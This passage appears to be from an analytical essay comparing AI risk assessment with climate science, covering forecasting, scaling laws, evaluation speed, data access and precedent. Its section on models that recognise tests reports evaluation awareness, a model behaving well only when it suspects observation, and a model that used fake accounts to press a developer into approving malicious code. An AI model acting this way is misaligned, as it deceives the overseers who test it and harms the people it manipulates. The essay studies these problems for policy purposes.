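Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that track records can show whom to believe. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never goes below 1%. With a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster scored higher. But the number is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, few of which concern rare events. A test designed to detect this particular error would need far fewer forecasts. Suppose someone gives a 1% probability to each of 300 unrelated events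 that are really one-in-a-million chances. Almost certainly none of them will happen, whereas if the chances really were 1%, there would be a 95% probability of at least one happening. The harder problem is finding 300 such questions that are relevant to an AI catastrophe.

They also make the political argument that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a guess doesn't provide one. They don't object to forecasts of AI milestones or to extinction forecasts as an academic exercise.

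Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that governments must judge many dangers with hardly any precedent, including nuclear escalation. Hickman, then a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, gives the example of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Beforehand, articles in Foreign Policy and Al Jazeera predicted that Russia would not invade, while President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility". Metaculus forecasters gave an invasion a 34% chance in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February.

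Ukraine is a favourable case for forecasters, though. Russia had already seized Crimea, its troops were visibly gathering at the border, and forecasters found out within three months whether they were right.

Hickman also argues that numbers make people's reasoning visible. In one example, a sceptic puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand after an AI-enabled cyberattack that shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance. These figures contradict each other, because they imply a risk of one in 100,000 from cases where the attack happens alone, ten times the sceptic's total. Hickman doesn't mention the contradiction, but it supports the case for numbers, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had only called the risk "negligible".

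The two sides are closer on policy than they seem. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose measures that help under a range of risk estimates, which is also the aim of robust decision making. And even though the IPCC can draw on physical models, it does not give probabilities for emissions scenarios.

### Scaling laws as a partial core

AI does have one set of regularities that researchers use for prediction. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. Its "loss" measures how badly it does so. A model that always gave the correct next piece of text a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and at 60% the loss would be 0.51. Scaling laws describe how loss falls as developers use more computing power:

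loss = E + A / Cᵇ

C is the computing power used in training, E is the loss that would remain however much computing power was used, and researchers fit a and b to past training runs. If b is 0.05, using ten times as much computing power reduces the part of the loss above E by 11%. Reducing it by another 11% takes another tenfold increase. So if computing power grows by the same factor every year, each year's improvement should be slightly smaller than the last.

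In November 2026 OpenAI published figures that do not fit this pattern. They give the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the models had not seen in training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Extending the old line from February would have given a further fall of about 0.02 by the end of November, while the new line gives about 0.12.

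The fall has several possible explanations. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks that OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, solved the problems, and then benefited from two years of research at once. In that case, the fall should slow down again. If AI has begun to speed up the research itself, the rapid fall may continue. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the fall is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that the sample of code was small. Whatever the cause, the episode shows how far scaling laws are from the physics behind climate models, in which the amount of heat that carbon dioxide absorbs doesn't depend on a company's research progress.

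Loss is also a poor guide to what a finished model can do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also had similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

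Even the date of an acceleration depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that three of four capability measures sped up when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In the 2026 data, the loss broke its trend, while two capability indices kept to theirs. A Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

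Scaling laws therefore predict loss from computing power, but not ability from loss or harm from ability. Climate scientists would be in a similar position if they could predict the concentration of carbon dioxide but had no agreed way to estimate the resulting temperature. A forecast of loss is still useful for building capability scenarios, but it cannot provide a probability of catastrophe.

### Models that recognise a test

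An ice sheet melts at the same rate whether or not glaciologists are measuring it, but AI models may behave differently when someone is testing them, and they increasingly detect tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines new models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

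A model that suspects it is being tested won't necessarily change what it does. Anthropic looked for cases in which it did, using tools that read a model's internal states. For Mythos 5.2, the company linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic did not report whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

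Suppose a model breaks its rules 20% of the time when it thinks the situation is real and 1% when it suspects a test. If it recognises half of the tests, assessors will observe a rate of 10.5%. If a successor with the same two rates recognises 96% of the tests, they will observe 1.8%. The successor would look about six times safer, although it behaves the same as the old model in real use.

Assessors already face this ambiguity. In an AISI test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models did better in such tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or greater awareness of being tested.

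People adapt to assessments too. If hospitals improve their email filters after a risk study, criminals may switch to fake phone calls. Companies may also change their behaviour to suit a measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes loss as a shared safety metric, and companies could agree not to go below a certain loss until they could monitor their models well enough. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that developers would then try to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

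Defenders of the climate analogy can answer that emissions also respond to warnings. The essay *Notes from the other existential risk*, by a climate campaigner, describes how China went from resisting climate targets to making over 80% of the world's solar panels. Clean energy on that scale is part of why climate scientists dropped RCP8.5. Anyone who assesses emissions has to account for how people respond to the assessment, and scenarios are a reasonable way to do that.

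A scenario can include the responses of attackers, companies and governments, but this does not solve the problem of a model that recognises a test. Thermometers still measure temperature correctly when governments cut emissions, whereas a test becomes unreliable if the model behaves well only under observation. Climate science has no method for handling this.

### A month and a half

An IPCC assessment cycle takes six or seven years. The United Nations panel on AI wrote its preliminary report in about a month and a half, its co-chair Maria Ressa said at the UN briefing on 1 July 2026. Its figures ran only to May, which Ressa said already felt "like a while ago".

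AI also changes far more between reports than the climate does. At the 2026 rate, seven years of carbon dioxide emissions add roughly 0.14°C of warming. If the length of software task that AI can complete doubles every seven months, it doubles 12 times in seven years, growing about 4,000-fold. If it doubles every four months, it grows two million-fold, though the measure would stop being meaningful long before then. Even with annual reports, the length would grow three- to eightfold between editions.

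A month and a half is long enough to review studies but not to run them. The trial with 153 novices tested AI models from mid-2025, and better models were available by the time the results came out in February 2026. A fast report must therefore combine recent measurements of capability with older evidence about harm. Readers can easily assume that the evidence about harm is as recent as the capability measurements.

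A short deadline probably also strengthens a panel's tendency to favour findings its members agree on. Ressa described the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people who must agree move towards moderate positions, and the most disputed findings take the most evidence and negotiation. Oppenheimer and colleagues described the same tendency in climate assessments.

But climate scientists also publish a global carbon budget every year, without new scenarios or approval from 195 governments. AI researchers can likewise update measurements and forecasts every few months and leave slower questions, such as how societies cope with job losses, to longer studies. AI changes too fast for the IPCC's timetable, but few of the IPCC's methods depend on that timetable.

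### Data inside the companies

Scientists have measured carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa in Hawaii since 1958 without needing an oil company's permission, but the most important data on AI belong to a few developers. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, admits that "labs rarely share this kind of data". Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that publishing the company's loss figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where it stood.

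Developers also assess their own products. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company publishes with redactions, assesses the danger from its own models and includes a review of that assessment by Claude, one of those models. The report is more than advertising, since it lists serious limitations, including that models may be aware of being tested more often than Anthropic believes. Still, a company would lose a great deal of money if it concluded that its best model was too dangerous to sell.

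Outside evaluators depend on the companies for access. METR checked Mythos 5.2 before release using an interface to the model and some information supplied by Anthropic. Anthropic did not pay for the work, but it could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. A separate METR assessment of AI research at Anthropic drew on much more internal information. Many of the people who understand these systems best work for the developers, so any expert panel faces the same conflicts of interest as Bommasani's plan for NeurIPS.

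Even published figures may not be comparable. Mowshowitz explains that a model's loss depends partly on the data it learned from and on its tokenizer, the program that divides text into pieces. Two companies could therefore report different losses for equally capable models. Climate modelling centres avoid much of this problem by running agreed experiments and reporting the results in common units.

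Governments and companies could reduce this difference. *Notes from the other existential risk* observes that climate change has billions of emitters, while AI has a handful of leading developers and perhaps one or two dozen states that matter. It should be easier to get data from five companies than from every farm, car and power station. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve 12 days after OpenAI published its own, so disclosure by one company can put pressure on another. Some laws now require disclosure too. Jackson and colleagues note that California requires developers of the most advanced models to publish risk assessments, and that New York requires them to report critical safety incidents.

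### Events without precedent

Scientists have traced the warming of the past century to human activity by comparing the temperature record with simulations of a world without human emissions. AI has caused no global catastrophe, so researchers have no similar record to compare with simulations. Lohn calls this lack of evidence fortunate, but it also makes the risk harder to estimate.

Assessors might try to extrapolate from small AI incidents to large ones, as astronomers do with asteroids. Suppose 1,000 incidents a year cost at least $1 million, 100 cost at least $10 million and ten cost at least $100 million. If the pattern continued, an incident costing at least $1 billion would occur about once a year, and one costing at least $100 billion about once a century.

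The extrapolation works for asteroids because large and small rocks follow the same physical laws. But losing control of an AI system would not just be a larger version of fraud, and next year's models could change the pattern. titotal makes a similar point about deaths in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. AI has killed so few people so far that extrapolating from those deaths would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but that estimate would describe present technology rather than the systems people worry about.

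Even the record of ordinary incidents may become harder to interpret. Jackson and colleagues expect AI to become so common in cyberattacks that researchers will struggle to find attacks made without it. To measure AI's contribution by comparing attacks made with and without it, researchers would then need trials in which some participants work without AI. Climate scientists, by contrast, can use measurements and ice cores from before industrialisation.

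A lack of modern observations doesn't make risk assessment pointless. The IPCC assesses some of the gravest climate risks, including the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet and the shutdown of the Atlantic currents, though nobody has observed either. But ice sheets collapsed in the distant past and left traces that geologists can date, and the physics of ice is partly known. The evidence on AI systems escaping human control consists of laboratory experiments and theoretical arguments, with no comparable record of past events.

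### Emissions and ice sheets as the closer comparison

Most of these objections compare AI risk with the best-understood part of climate science, the warming that follows from given emissions. A projection for 2100 also needs a forecast or assumption about what people will do, and some of the gravest possible outcomes depend on poorly understood processes.

| | Warming from given emissions | Future emissions | Ice-sheet collapse | AI catastrophe |
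|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested theory | Strong | Weak | Partial | Very weak, except for loss |
| Reacts to assessment | No | Yes | No | Yes, and may distort tests |
| Can change greatly within seven years | No | Yes, through policy and prices | No, though estimates can | Yes |
| Key data in private hands | No | Partly | No | Mostly |
| Precedent | Yes | None for the coming century | Only in the distant past | None |

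Future emissions resemble AI risk in most respects. They depend on inventions, elections and prices, and economists have no law that predicts these decades ahead. Climate scientists had scenarios designed for such questions, yet they kept using RCP8.5 for years after its assumptions had begun to look odd. The relevant precedent for AI is this experience with emissions scenarios, which is less encouraging than the success of climate physics.

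Experts on ice-sheet collapse, like experts on AI risk, disagree about whether some of the processes that could cause a disaster will occur at all. Structured elicitation let glaciologists report that uncertainty without pretending to resolve it. The comparison is limited, though, because glaciologists can measure the same ice every year, while AI researchers have to ask whether results from one model apply to the next.

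A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that AI, unlike climate, has no baseline without mitigation from which analysts can calculate how much a policy would help. Companies make their AI systems controllable in order to sell them, the reader said, so safety work is part of ordinary product development. This is a good point, but the climate baseline has become unclear for much the same reason. Companies now build solar farms because they are cheap, whether or not they care about the climate, and none of the 2026 emissions scenarios describes a world without climate policy. In both fields, researchers can avoid the problem by stating what level of protection they assume.

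The analogy also holds for a mistake in communication. According to *Notes from the other existential risk*, many people came to see 1.5°C of warming as a cliff edge, although the science described many thresholds at different temperatures. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain that all was not lost. The essay argues that there is a similar fixation on when artificial general intelligence will arrive. AI's abilities develop unevenly, so a system could become dangerous in one field years before it matched people in others.

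### Nuclear safety and epidemiology

Some researchers look to nuclear engineering instead. Nuclear regulators can inspect plants and require operators to report faults, and similar powers over AI companies would help with getting data that the companies now keep to themselves. Nuclear engineering's method of calculating risk transfers less well because, as Jackson and colleagues explain, it assumes that engineers can identify most kinds of failure in advance. That is reasonable for a reactor, but a general-purpose AI system can fail in ways nobody has listed, and its output may hide the error.

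Epidemiology is closer to AI than climate science is, both in speed and in the way people respond to forecasts. If 1,000 people are newly infected and each infected person infects 1.5 others, the fifth round of infection would add about 7,600 cases. If people read that forecast and stay at home, so that each infected person infects only 0.9 others, that round would add about 590, and the forecast would be wrong because people acted on it. Epidemiologists deal with this by updating their forecasts every week and stating what behaviour they assume, and AI forecasters could do both.

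Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting one another's answers. Researchers tested it on forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies, and it worked as well as scoring against real outcomes. The organisers of the 2022 tournament used it for AI risks whose outcomes would not be known for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor object that forecasters with little evidence may simply repeat the last published median, which would make them agree more without making them more accurate.

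Epidemiologists can learn from many past outbreaks, and a virus cannot detect a clinical trial and behave differently, as an AI system might during testing. Epidemiological forecasts are also most useful over weeks, while many questions about AI concern decades. For those questions, climate science has the most relevant experience, because its researchers have long assessed distant outcomes that depend on political choices.
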